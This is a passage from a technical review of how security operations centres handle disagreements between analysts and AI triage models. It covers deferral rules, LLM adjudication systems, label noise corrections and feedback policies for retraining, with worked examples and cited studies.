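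A review is also pointless if its result can't change what the SOC does. At a cost ratio of 10, the SOC should close the alerts that only the analyst flagged, whatever a reviewer decides. Even among those that an independent reviewer also calls malicious, there are about 15 harmless alerts for every attack, so closing them is cheaper. At a ratio of 200, the SOC should escalate the alerts that only the model flagged, again whatever the reviewer decides. Even among those the reviewer calls benign, there are only about 111 harmless alerts for every attack, so escalating them is cheaper. With a reviewer like this, the SOC should therefore review only the 927 alerts that the model alone flagged if the ratio is 10, only the 1,897 that the analyst alone flagged if it is 200, and both groups if it is 50.

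Mammography screening is a useful comparison, since many European programmes have two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays and refer disagreements to a third reader or a group discussion. Researchers have tested such arbitration in trials, more recently with AI as one of the readers. Arbitration can't find a cancer that neither reader suspected, and reviewing disputed alerts likewise can't find an attack that both the analyst and the model missed. The two settings differ in other ways. Both radiologists see the same images, whereas an analyst and a model may have searched different logs. Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of the readers' mistakes, but a SOC may never learn that an alert it closed was a real attack. A screening programme can take days to decide, while an attacker may need only hours. Attackers also change their behaviour to avoid detection, which tumours don't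 do.

### Learning when to hand over an alert

Adjudication as described so far requires the analyst to judge every alert, and few SOCs have enough analyst time for that. With deferral, the model sends some alerts to the analyst and decides the rest itself. The simplest version sends an alert to the analyst when the model's confidence is low. But an alert that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the analyst, in which case deferring achieves little.

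Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the human's errors into account. They train a classifier *h*, which gives verdicts, together with a rule *r*, which is 1 if the system hands a case to the human and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to minimise

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓ_exp(*x*, *y*, *m*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

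Here *x* is the model's information about the case, *y* is the true class and *m* is the human's verdict. The two ℓ terms are the losses from the classifier's decision and the human's, and E is the average over all cases. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the loss from whichever of the two decided it. The human's loss can include a term for review time.

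If every mistake costs the same and the human's time is free, the best rule is to hand over a case when

max P(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(*m* = *y* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the classifier's best guess is right, and the right side is the chance that the analyst is right. If the classifier assigns a 93% probability to its verdict on a tunnel alert and analysts are right about 98% of such alerts, the alert should go to an analyst. If analysts are right about only 90% of them, the classifier's verdict should stand.

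The loss jumps whenever a decision changes, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replace it with a smooth version that treats handing over as an extra class, written ⊥:

L_CE = −log *p_y*(*x*) − 1{*m* = *y*} log *p*_⊥(*x*)

The model divides a total score of 1 among "malicious", "benign" and "hand over". The first term of the training loss rewards a high score for the true class, and the second rewards a high score for "hand over", but only on training cases that the human got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

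Training the two parts together lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the human finds difficult. In one simulation, the human was highly reliable on one group of cases and the classifier could draw only a straight boundary between classes. Joint training was 6.4 points more accurate than training a classifier and a model of the human separately, but only with a variant of the loss that ignored the true class whenever the human had been right. With the standard loss, the methods tied. There was also hardly any difference in detecting hate speech. In an image recognition test with 2,000 training examples, joint training reached 70% accuracy and separate training 62%. This advantage with scarce data matters to SOCs because they have few confirmed attacks to learn from.

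The method needs separate records of the true class, *y*, and the human's verdict, *m*. If a SOC uses the analyst's disposition as the truth, *m* always equals *y* in the training data and the analyst appears infallible. The model would then learn to send every alert to the analyst, unless training includes a penalty for each review.

A SOC also has to give the two kinds of mistake different costs. Take the analyst from the running example, and suppose that a false closure costs 50 times as much as a false escalation and a review costs a tenth of one. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the expected costs are

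close: 50*p*

escalate: 1 − *p*

hand over: 0.2 × 50*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1

Handing the alert to the analyst has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.5% and 7.3%. The model should close the alert if *p* is lower, and escalate it without waiting for the analyst if *p* is higher. This assumes that the analyst's error rates are the same for every alert.

### When the analyst's skill or workload changes

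The range depends on how tired and busy the analyst is, as well as on the alert. If a tired analyst misses 40% of attacks instead of 20%, the range shrinks to between 0.7% and 3.8%. If the analyst is as accurate as before but a long queue makes a review half as bad as a false escalation, it shrinks to between 1.5% and 3.7%. Once a review is more than about 0.69 times as bad as a false escalation, the model should never hand over an alert. A rule trained on the analyst's earlier decisions would keep using the old range.

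Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to solve this problem with a rule that keeps learning. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025), four classifiers vote on whether an alert is normal or a threat of low, medium, high or critical severity. A separate program then accepts their answer or hands the alert to an analyst, and learns from rewards after each decision (reinforcement learning). The program leaves the classifiers unchanged, unlike Mozannar and Sontag's method.

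The program loses five points if it hands over an alert and the analyst agrees with the classifiers. If the analyst changes the priority, the program gains between one point for an alert that turns out to be normal and nine for a critical one. It neither gains nor loses points for accepting the classifiers' answer, even if the answer is wrong. If later rewards are ignored, handing over an alert that may be critical raises the expected score only when the chance of an error is above 5/14, or about 36%. An alert labelled "normal" with a 10% chance of being critical would therefore stay closed. The designers say a SOC can change these values, and a SOC that is worried about missing attacks would have to change them.

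Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of alerts, at about 400 an hour, using two public datasets of network traffic. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews. Each review took from one minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. They compared their program with the classifiers alone and with a fixed rule that sent an alert to the analyst when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

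On the UNSW-NB15 data, the program left 197 critical alerts with the wrong priority, compared with 1,154 under the fixed rule and 1,344 for the classifiers alone. It also learned to hand over fewer alerts, from 16 an hour at the start to 10 at the end. But the researchers left alerts that the classifiers called normal out of its queue, because those labels were always correct on this data. A SOC couldn't know in advance that such labels were correct, and its false closures would be among those alerts.

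On the other collection, CICIDS2017, the workload was so heavy that the analyst's time ran out after the program had considered only 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones. The remaining 90% kept the priority the classifiers had given them. For an equal share of alerts, the program left three threats labelled "normal", while the classifiers alone left 3,007. The system puts alerts with the highest predicted priority first, so an attack that the classifiers wrongly label "normal" goes to the back of the queue.

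Neither test shows how the program responds to a change in the analyst's skill, because the simulated analyst always gave the correct answer. The rewards could even train the program badly, because they depend on whether the analyst disagrees with the classifiers, not on who is right. If tired analysts accept whatever the classifiers suggest, the program loses points for consulting them and learns to do so less often, even about attacks. It gains points when careless analysts change correct priorities, and so learns to consult them more often.

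A wrong answer would also affect later alerts with the same features, because the system stores the analyst's priorities and reuses them. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no way to revise stored priorities, and suggest regular audits or a second analyst's approval. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that keep learning while the available experts change.

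### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to create a dispute between copies of a language model. One copy, the investigator, searches the SIEM and gives a verdict, citing the records that support it. A second, the reviewer, checks the verdict against those records without seeing the investigator's reasoning. It can object that a cited fact isn't in the records, that a record contradicts the verdict, or that a particular piece of missing evidence could change the verdict. A third, the judge, then decides or asks the investigator for more evidence, but it has to decide by the third round.

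In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The investigator was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The reviewer replied that there were no failed logins and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge found no concrete evidence of an attack and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

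Under its instructions, the judge must form its own impression from the search results before weighing the two arguments, and must base its confidence on the quality of the evidence, not on how persuasive the arguments are. This is sensible, but the main test shows little about how well it works, because the judge never had to reject a forceful argument that was wrong. The judge overturned the investigator on 31 of 1,247 alerts, each time after a strong objection from the reviewer, and was right every time. On the other 1,216, the reviewer raised only weak objections.

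The judge can't close an alert merely because the searches found nothing. Some attacks leave only one trace, such as a single web request, so the alert itself may be the only evidence. When their searches returned no records, the five simpler set-ups dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of these dismissals, the same share as in the whole test, so the dismissed alerts were as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

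Tsegai and colleagues tested what each role contributed by removing the roles in turn on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attack alerts. The error counts below follow from their reported precision and recall. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Roles | Attacks missed | False escalations | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and reviewer, who decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
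| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attacks as the investigator alone. It made four fewer false escalations but used more than five times as many tokens, and the difference in F1 score (0.952 against 0.917) was not statistically significant. Removing the judge and letting the reviewer decide made the results significantly worse than the full system's, which is a reason not to give the final decision to whoever is assigned to raise objections.

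By these counts, the investigator and judge without a reviewer would be better for any SOC that considers a false closure more than 1.5 times as bad as a false escalation. They also used less than half as many tokens as the full system. But they missed only two fewer attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The main test also suggests that the review did little to catch attacks. All 31 of the judge's reversals cleared harmless alerts, and none caught an attack the investigator had dismissed. AIDA's much lower miss rate than the simpler set-ups must therefore come mainly from how its investigator searches and the instructions it follows. A SOC that wants to copy AIDA could start with those and add a judge if false escalations remain a problem. The full system costs about 11 cents an alert with GPT-4.1, so reviewing the 2,824 disputed alerts in the running example would cost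 roughly $300.

On a second simulated network, with 20 attack alerts among 337, the judge corrected seven wrong escalations and AIDA missed one attack, which was part of a scan for hidden web directories. The investigator searched for the web address in the alert, but the scan had requested that address only once, so the search found only the original alert. The reviewer and the judge worked from the same incomplete evidence, and all three agreed to close the alert.

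## Turning disagreements into training data

After a SOC has decided what to do with a disputed alert, it still has to decide whether to train the model on it. Dispositions are the easiest labels to collect because analysts record them anyway. But when analysts choose a disposition, they are often deciding something other than whether the alert was an attack.

### What a disposition records

Sophos, a British security company, monitors other organisations' networks. Its analysts decide whether each alert belongs in an investigation, a file of related alerts and logs that goes to the customer with suggested remedies. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system trained to predict that decision. The training labels therefore record whether an alert seemed worth more work. An analyst might leave out both false alarms and real but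 trivial attack attempts, and the labels wouldn't distinguish between them.

Which alerts are worth more work also changes over time. An alert about a known attacker's address deserves escalation until the firewall blocks that address, after which analysts can dismiss it. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses this example to explain why a model should learn from recent dispositions instead of accumulating old ones. It also doesn't treat conflicting dispositions as errors in the data, because two analysts may label the same alert differently when they know different things or apply different standards. This view is reasonable if the model's job is to apply the SOC's current policy, but it doesn't help the SOC find out whether that policy dismisses real attacks.

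An analyst's disposition sometimes reflects steps already taken against the attack. Banstola and colleagues found that on two of the university's tickets, the analyst accepted the agent's malicious verdict but deleted its recommended action because the user's account was already disabled or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. A model trained on "no action" for these tickets could learn that such attacks need no response.

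A SOC can avoid much of this confusion by recording the cause of an alert, the need for a response and the reason for closing it in separate fields. A model that recognises attacks can then learn from the cause, and a model that orders the queue can learn from the need for a response. The distinction matters because a label also affects later alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) contrasts triage, which deals with the alerts a rule produces, with narrowing the rule, which is permanent. Training on a disposition falls between the two, since the rule still fires but the model gives later alerts of the same kind a lower score.

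### Where the wrong labels are

Suppose the SOC in the running example has settled these definitions and uses the analyst's verdicts as labels. The analyst labels 2,140 alerts malicious, of which 160 (7.5%) are attacks. Of the 17,860 alerts the analyst labels benign, 40 (0.2%) are attacks, but those 40 are a fifth of all the attacks in the queue.

Later investigation corrects most of the wrong malicious labels. If senior staff investigate all 2,140 escalated alerts and judge every one correctly, they will relabel 1,980 as benign. The SOC then has 20,000 labels, of which 99.8% are right, but 40 attacks are still labelled harmless and only 160 are labelled as attacks. Nobody investigates the closed alerts, so those 40 labels stay wrong unless the attacker does something else that people notice.

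The timing of labels at Sophos follows this pattern. An alert outside any investigation gets its benign label at once, while an alert inside one generally gets its label after the review and any repairs. Turcotte and colleagues say customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are correct by the time the model trains on them. But customers are more likely to notice, and so to report, a mistake in an investigation they receive than in an alert an analyst closed.

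How much the remaining errors matter depends on whether they are random. Let *p* be the true probability of an attack for alerts with certain features. If the analyst misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless alerts regardless of those features, the share of such alerts that the analyst labels malicious is

*q* = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

A higher *p* always gives a higher *q*, so a model that predicts the analyst's labels perfectly will still rank alerts in the right order. It can even do better than the analyst. If 100 attacks look alike and the analyst labels 80 of them malicious, the model learns that such alerts are usually malicious and can flag all 100.

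This stops working if the analyst always misses the same type of attack. If the 40 missed attacks all arrived through a program the analyst trusts, the model would learn to label attacks through that program as harmless. More labels from the same analyst would only make the model more confident in this mistake.

### Five feedback policies

A feedback policy determines which verdicts become training labels and with what weight. The table shows several policies applied to the running example before anyone investigates the escalated alerts, assuming that the reviewer of disputed alerts makes as many errors as the analyst and makes them independently.

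| Policy | Labels used | Labelled malicious | Attacks among these | Attacks labelled benign | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's verdict | 20,000 | 2,140 | 160 | 40 | 2,020 |
| Model's verdict | 20,000 | 1,170 | 180 | 20 | 1,010 |
| Disputed alerts left out | 17,176 | 243 | 144 | 4 | 103 |
| Adjudicated alerts only | 2,824 | 319 | 42 | 10 | about 290 |
| Adjudicated and undisputed alerts | 20,000 | 562 | 186 | 14 | about 390 |

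Using the analyst's verdict as the label requires no extra work. It is the best choice when analysts know things that the model can't look up, as with the student tunnels at the university, and when someone investigates the alerts they escalate. The SOC should record the analyst's verdict before the analyst sees the model's, so that the label is independent.

Keeping the model's verdict gives half as many wrong labels in this example, because the invented model makes half as many errors of each kind. But a model that trains on its own verdicts learns nothing about its mistakes, and the 20 attacks it missed are labeled harmless in its training data. The policy makes more sense when a strong, expensive model labels alerts for a smaller, cheaper one.

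The SOC would also need evidence that the model is more reliable than its analysts on the same kind of alert, and its reliability may differ between malicious and benign labels. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test with 794 cases, an AI agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and 73.4% of false positives. The paper says experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% and 70–80% respectively, based on SOC operational data. These figures give the agent's "benign" verdict a likelihood ratio of about 0.04, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for the analysts. Its "malicious" verdict has a ratio of 3.6, within the analysts' range of 2.8 to 4.5. The agent would therefore be a better source of benign labels, but not clearly of malicious ones. This comparison is rough because the analysts' figures don't come from the same cases.

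A model can also score well overall but fail to recognise one type of attack. AIDA, the multi-agent system from the previous section, caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two most common kinds of attack in its main test. But Tsegai and colleagues report that it missed all three alerts about attackers looking for network services to exploit. Three alerts are too few to establish a weakness, but a SOC that trained another model on AIDA's verdicts would pass those mistakes on to the new model.

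Leaving out disputed alerts gives the cleanest large set of labels and requires neither a reviewer nor an estimate of error rates. It suits disputes about the meaning of "malicious", where neither verdict is an error. However, it removes 52 of the 200 attacks, including the 16 that the analyst caught and the model missed. The model could learn the most from those 16.

Adjudicated labels are worth collecting when the reviewer can find new evidence. If the reviewer were no better than the analyst, 277 of the 319 malicious labels would still be wrong. Training only on disputed alerts would also leave out typical attacks and typical harmless alerts. Adding the alerts on which the analyst and the model agreed fills this gap and gives the SOC a training set with about a fifth as many wrong labels as the analyst alone would produce.

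The remaining policy is to weight each label by its estimated reliability. In the running example, an alert that only the model flags has a 3.9% chance of being an attack, so it would enter training as 3.9% malicious and 96.1% benign. Alerts that both the analyst and the model flag would count as 59% malicious, those that only the analyst flags as 0.84%, and those that neither flags as 0.02%. Summed over all alerts in the queue, these fractions give the correct total of 200 attacks. Weighting also spares the SOC from giving every alert flagged only by the model the same label, which would mark either 36 attacks as benign or 891 harmless alerts as malicious.

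When nobody can review disputed alerts and the SOC knows the error rates, weighting is the best way to use them. For future versions of their system, Turcotte and colleagues suggest the simpler options of weighting labels by the analyst's experience or giving a label more weight when several analysts have given it to the same kind of alert. In the European exercise, however, years of experience didn't predict how well analysts explained their decisions, so a SOC should measure an analyst's error rates if it can.

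### Correcting the training loss

Known error rates also allow a SOC to train on the analyst's labels alone and correct for their errors on average. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that is larger the worse its prediction fits the label. Nagarajan Natarajan and three co-authors published a corrected loss in 2013. Let *a* be the share of attacks labelled benign and *b* the share of harmless alerts labelled malicious. If ℓ_M and ℓ_B are the ordinary losses for the labels "malicious" and "benign", the corrected losses are

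label "malicious": [(1 − *b*) ℓ_M − *a* ℓ_B] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

label "benign": [(1 − *a*) ℓ_B − *b* ℓ_M] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

For the analyst in the running example, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. The analyst labels an attack "malicious" 80% of the time and "benign" 20%. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly ℓ_M, the loss the attack would have had with the right label. The same works for harmless alerts. Over many alerts, the effects of the wrong labels cancel out, even though the correction can't identify which labels are wrong.

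For example, setting ℓ_M to 1 and ℓ_B to 0 counts attacks, because each true attack should contribute 1 and each harmless alert 0. A malicious label then contributes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a benign label contributes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The contributions from the 2,140 malicious and 17,860 benign labels add up to 200, the true number of attacks.

But when attacks are rare, the result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. The same labels would imply 479 attacks if the SOC believed that the analyst wrongly flagged 9% of harmless alerts instead of 10%, and −87 if it believed the rate was 11%. A SOC that can't measure the rate of false escalations to within a fraction of a percentage point shouldn't use this correction on the whole queue. It is safer on a group of alerts in which attacks are common. The method also assumes that errors are random, so it can't correct for a type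 of attack that the analyst always misses.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each labeller's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at the truth, usually the majority verdict. It then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the current guess.
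2. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each alert is an attack, which becomes the new guess.

The first step counts an alert with a 70% chance of being an attack as 0.7 of an attack and 0.3 of a harmless alert. The second step is the calculation from the section on choosing a verdict. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Verdicts from one analyst and one model aren't enough to estimate how often each is wrong. The verdicts fall into four groups whose shares must add up to 100%, which gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns: the share of alerts that are attacks and two error rates for each labeller. A third labeller raises both counts to seven, so the method can work if the three make independent errors.

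For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 suspicious alerts are attacks. The model and two analysts, each as reliable as the analyst in the running example, label all the alerts independently. The next table gives the expected number of alerts in each group and the probability of an attack after one round.

| Flagged by | Alerts | Majority verdict | Estimate after one round | True share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
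| All three | 116 | Malicious | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The model and one analyst | 64 | Malicious | 88% | 89% |
| Both analysts | 20 | Malicious | 70% | 63% |
| The model alone | 40 | Benign | 12% | 18% |
| One analyst alone | 144 | Benign | 4% | 4% |
| Nobody | 616 | Benign | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The majority verdict marks 200 alerts as malicious. Each analyst flagged 168 of these and 72 of the other 800, so we first estimate that an analyst catches 84% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of harmless alerts. The model appears to catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%. We use these rates to calculate the probabilities in the fourth column, where a verdict shared by two analysts against the model already counts as weaker evidence than one shared by an analyst and the model. After the third round, every estimated rate is within one percentage point of its true value (80% and 10% for the analysts, 90% and 5% for the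 model).

A second analyst can serve as the third labeller by independently labelling only a random sample of alerts. The SOC could then use the resulting error rates for the rest of the queue, but the sample has to contain enough attacks to estimate those rates. If both analysts make the same mistakes because they read the same incomplete logs, the method will treat their agreement as evidence and may count the model's correct verdicts as errors.

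### Twenty years of learning from analysts

*Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2004) presented ALAC (Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification), an early system that learned from analysts' decisions. Pietraszek assumed that analysts review most alerts promptly, because otherwise there would be too few labels to train a classifier.

ALAC had two modes. As a recommender, it classified each alert and left the decision to the analyst. As an agent, it also discarded some alerts automatically. *Alert classification to reduce false positives in intrusion* (2007), the slides for Pietraszek's doctoral defence, reports a false negative rate of 2.5% and a false positive rate of 3.8% for the recommender on a public collection of test traffic. On a second data set, the rates were 0.3% and 12%. The agent made a similar number of errors while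 discarding more than 66% of the false positives. ALAC already gave different weights to different kinds of error, and it retrained in batches whose size depended on its current accuracy.

By 2016 some companies had far more activity than analysts could label. In *AI²*, Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues therefore used software to choose which cases an analyst reviewed. Each day their system computed 24 measures of each user's behaviour, such as the number of successful logins, and ranked users by how unusual those measures were. An analyst labelled the most unusual cases as normal or as a type of attack. A classifier learned from those labels, and its predictions helped choose the next day's cases.

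Veeramachaneni and colleagues tested the system on three months of data from an online platform, or 3.6 billion log lines. In the twelfth week, with the analyst reviewing 200 cases a day, it detected 86.8% of reported attacks, compared with 7.9% for the ranking by unusualness alone. The improvement averaged about 3.4-fold over all 12 weeks. They acknowledge that unreported attacks count as legitimate activity in the data, which is the same problem as the 40 wrong benign labels in the running example.

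Later researchers tried to choose more carefully which cases to label. In a 2022 simulation listed by Ndichu and colleagues, Kim and Dán asked analysts only about alerts that could change a decision, and got about three times as much benefit from each label.

AACT returned to learning from ordinary dispositions. Its key features describe how analysts have recently treated similar alerts. For example, one feature is the share of alerts of the same type at the same customer that analysts investigated in the past day, week or month. AACT also calculates such rates across all customers, and for the users and machines named in the alert. Because these rates change as analysts work, the classifier can respond to a new trend without retraining.

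In a six-month live test at Sophos covering about 3.1 million alerts, AACT closed 61% before an analyst saw them. Turcotte and colleagues estimate a false negative rate of 1.36%, based on a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but sent to analysts instead. They counted an alert as a false negative if the analysts who reviewed it judged that it should have been investigated. The rate therefore measures how closely AACT matched the analysts' judgment, and it doesn't count attacks that they would have dismissed. For all but two of the false negatives, the same security event had raised another alert that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions resulted from analysts' labeling errors.

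AACT doesn't train on alerts that it closed itself. Of the 1.2 million alerts available for an offline evaluation, the researchers removed 728,834 for this reason and kept 474,034. The sample of alerts sent to people supplied labels for the kinds that AACT usually closes. Without that sample, the training data would gradually have lost those kinds of alert.

### REFINE's written instructions

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work for the technology company Baidu, use dispositions to revise a document rather than retrain a classifier. The document, which they call a skill, gives a language-model agent instructions on what principles to apply, what evidence to weigh, how to treat unusual cases and when to look something up. Their method, REFINE, rewrites the skill so that the agent closes as many harmless alerts as possible without dismissing any that analysts had escalated.

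It starts with an evolution set, 100 past alerts of one type with their dispositions. A language model studies the whole set and writes a first skill. The method then repeats the following steps until it has used 1,000 trial runs on single alerts:

1. Choose five alerts, with missed threats first, wrongly escalated alerts second and correctly handled alerts last.
2. Run the agent on them and give a language model its reasoning and its mistakes.
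3. Let that model revise the skill up to three times, keeping a revision only if recall (the share of threats escalated) doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
4. If a revision misses no threat among the five, test it on all 100 alerts and consider it as a basis for further revisions.

At the end, REFINE picks the most accurate skill that missed no threat in the evolution set. If no skill qualifies, the alerts go to people.

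One run on NTLM-Hash alerts shows why the last test matters. These alerts concern programs that access the part of Windows that holds login credentials. The evolution set had eight threats and 92 harmless alerts. The first skill caught all eight threats but wrongly escalated 44 harmless alerts. A revision that made an exception for trusted local programs raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.86 but dismissed two threats. A later version reached 0.94 but dismissed one threat, a little-known program with a valid digital signature but no information about its identity. The final version required escalation in such cases and missed no threats, so REFINE chose it even though its accuracy was lower, at 0.91.

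The researchers then tested the final skills on 150 later alerts of each type. The table compares DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available language model, with and without REFINE's skill. Each figure averages three runs.

| Alerts | Accuracy on evolution set, without → with | Later accuracy, without → with | Later recall, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.550 → 0.780 | 0.490 → 0.630 | 0.977 → 1.000 |
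| Suspicious programs on a machine (Host-Process) | 0.660 → 0.763 | 0.720 → 0.777 | 0.773 → 0.807 |
| Access to login credentials (NTLM-Hash) | 0.217 → 0.907 | 0.547 → 0.537 | 0.827 → 1.000 |
| Contact with an attacker's server (PROC2_HEYE) | 0.917 → 0.990 | 0.887 → 0.983 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

REFINE escalated every later threat for three of the four types, although one of these had only five threats. For the fourth type, Host-Process, its recall was 0.807, so it dismissed about a fifth of the 60 threats. Two general methods for improving an agent's instructions, GEPA and ACE, did worse on those alerts, with recalls of 0.490 and 0.580. ACE had reached 0.992 on the past alerts in the evolution set. Even when Chen and colleagues picked only the ACE instructions that had missed no threats in that set, recall on the later Host-Process alerts was 0.575.

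The rise from 0.217 to 0.907 on the NTLM-Hash alerts didn't carry over to later ones, where accuracy was slightly lower with the skill than without it. The company had installed new security software, and employees had started using new applications. Programs absent from the evolution set caused 87.7% of the later harmless alerts, and the skill dismissed only 47.4% of those, compared with 87.5% for familiar programs. The skill was still useful because the agent missed none of the 19 threats with it and about three without it, while closing only slightly fewer of the 131 harmless alerts (about 62 instead of 66).

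Chen and colleagues plan for such changes by building a new evolution set from recent alerts instead of adding to the old one. A SOC would build the new set when a check of closed alerts finds a missed threat or accuracy drops noticeably. They also ran REFINE with a second language model, Kimi-K2.6. It missed no threats in any of the four evolution sets, but they report no results for it on later alerts.

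REFINE's strict rule about missed threats depends on accurate escalation labels. In the running example, 1,980 of the 2,140 alerts that the analyst escalates are harmless, and a skill that had to escalate all 2,140 would close far fewer harmless alerts. A SOC should therefore apply the rule after its investigators have corrected the labels. A separate problem is that the method would reward a skill for closing attacks that analysts had wrongly closed.

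### Weights, instructions and stored memory

A classifier such as AACT stores most of what it has learned as numbers, called weights in a neural network. Retraining can combine evidence from hundreds of thousands of labels and takes Sophos only about 26 minutes. But it is hard to find what a single wrong label changed, and harder to undo the change without retraining. *CORTEX* also argues that purely statistical models can fail on new patterns and need a large, up-to-date history of labels.

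People can read and correct written instructions. REFINE's skills are about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long, short enough for an analyst to check. But one new sentence can affect many alerts at once, as the exception for trusted programs did.

Stored memory, which keeps past cases or lessons from them for use on later alerts, is usually the quickest to change. In the Sophos system, an analyst's action reaches the database of recent decisions within five minutes and affects the score of the next similar alert. The analysts' screen shows each alert's score from 0 to 10 and the features that contributed most, such as the share of similar alerts that colleagues investigated, so an analyst can see when a high score merely reflects what the team did last week. Memory can grow too large to check. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ACE, which keeps adding rules to a playbook, produced playbooks of 18,000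 to 58,000 tokens, and the agent had to read the whole playbook for every alert.

Analysts at the university could also edit the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that set out its workflow and report layout, and save their own versions. Banstola and colleagues compared how much of the agent's wording reached the final report under each prompt.

| Prompt | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
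|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Reuse doesn't measure accuracy, because an analyst can copy a wrong report as easily as a correct one. The revised default changed only the layout, and median reuse was 24 points higher with it than with the original. Much of the benefit of the analysts' own prompts may therefore come from producing reports that looked the way they wanted. The analysts also chose which prompt to use on each ticket, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

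A SOC can still learn from these edits if it records why analysts made them. Analysts seldom corrected the agent in conversation, sending messages that the researchers counted as interventions on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The most common were demands for raw evidence and requests for another format. On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. The final report shows that the analyst was more confident than the agent, but not what the analyst knew that the agent didn't. A one-sentence reason, such as "students often run these tunnels", would be more useful for revising the instructions than the changed verdict.

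### When the model should keep its own answer

If the model is already more accurate than the analyst, training on the analyst's labels might make it worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is about this kind of situation, in which a weaker supervisor (the "teacher") trains a stronger model (the "student"). A student can outperform its teacher if it learns the general pattern in the labels without copying the individual mistakes, as when the model flags all 100 similar attacks even though the analyst labelled only 80 of them correctly.

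One way to encourage this is to let the student's own answer count in the training loss:

L = (1 − α) CE(*t*, *s*) + α CE(*ŝ*, *s*)

Here *s* is the student's probability that the alert is an attack, *t* is the teacher's label, and *ŝ* is the student's current answer rounded to "malicious" or "benign". CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the student gives less probability to the label. The SOC chooses α between 0 and 1. At 0 the student learns only from the teacher's label, and higher values give more weight to *ŝ*.

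Suppose the student considers a certain kind of alert malicious, but analysts label only a share *w* of those alerts malicious. The loss is lowest when the student's probability is (1 − α)*w* + α. With α at 0.3, that probability stays above 50% as long as analysts label more than about 29% of the alerts malicious. Without the extra term, the threshold would be 50%. The student can therefore keep its answer when most of the analysts' labels disagree with it, but not when nearly all of them do. The formula doesn't account for whether the student is right, so a confident but mistaken model would also keep its mistakes.

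*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines the theory. For classification, it concludes that the teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors. For regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class, it proves under certain assumptions that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

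In that setting, a student that still disagrees with its teacher after training has improved by at least the amount of the disagreement. A natural explanation is that the labels the student couldn't reproduce were the teacher's mistakes, which didn't fit any pattern it could learn.

This doesn't hold in a SOC when the analyst has information that the model lacks. If the university's agent had kept its own answer, it would have stayed uncertain about every new student tunnel. But if a tired analyst dismissed an alert that looked just like 50 earlier attacks, the model's answer would be the right one to keep.

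The SOC can often tell these cases apart by asking the analyst what fact decided the verdict, then rerunning the model on the alert with that fact included. If the model then agrees, the SOC should keep the analyst's label and add the fact to the model's instructions or the data it can search. If the analyst can't name such a fact, and the model has a better record on that type of alert, the SOC should leave the label out of training until someone has reviewed the case.

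## How each feedback policy can go wrong

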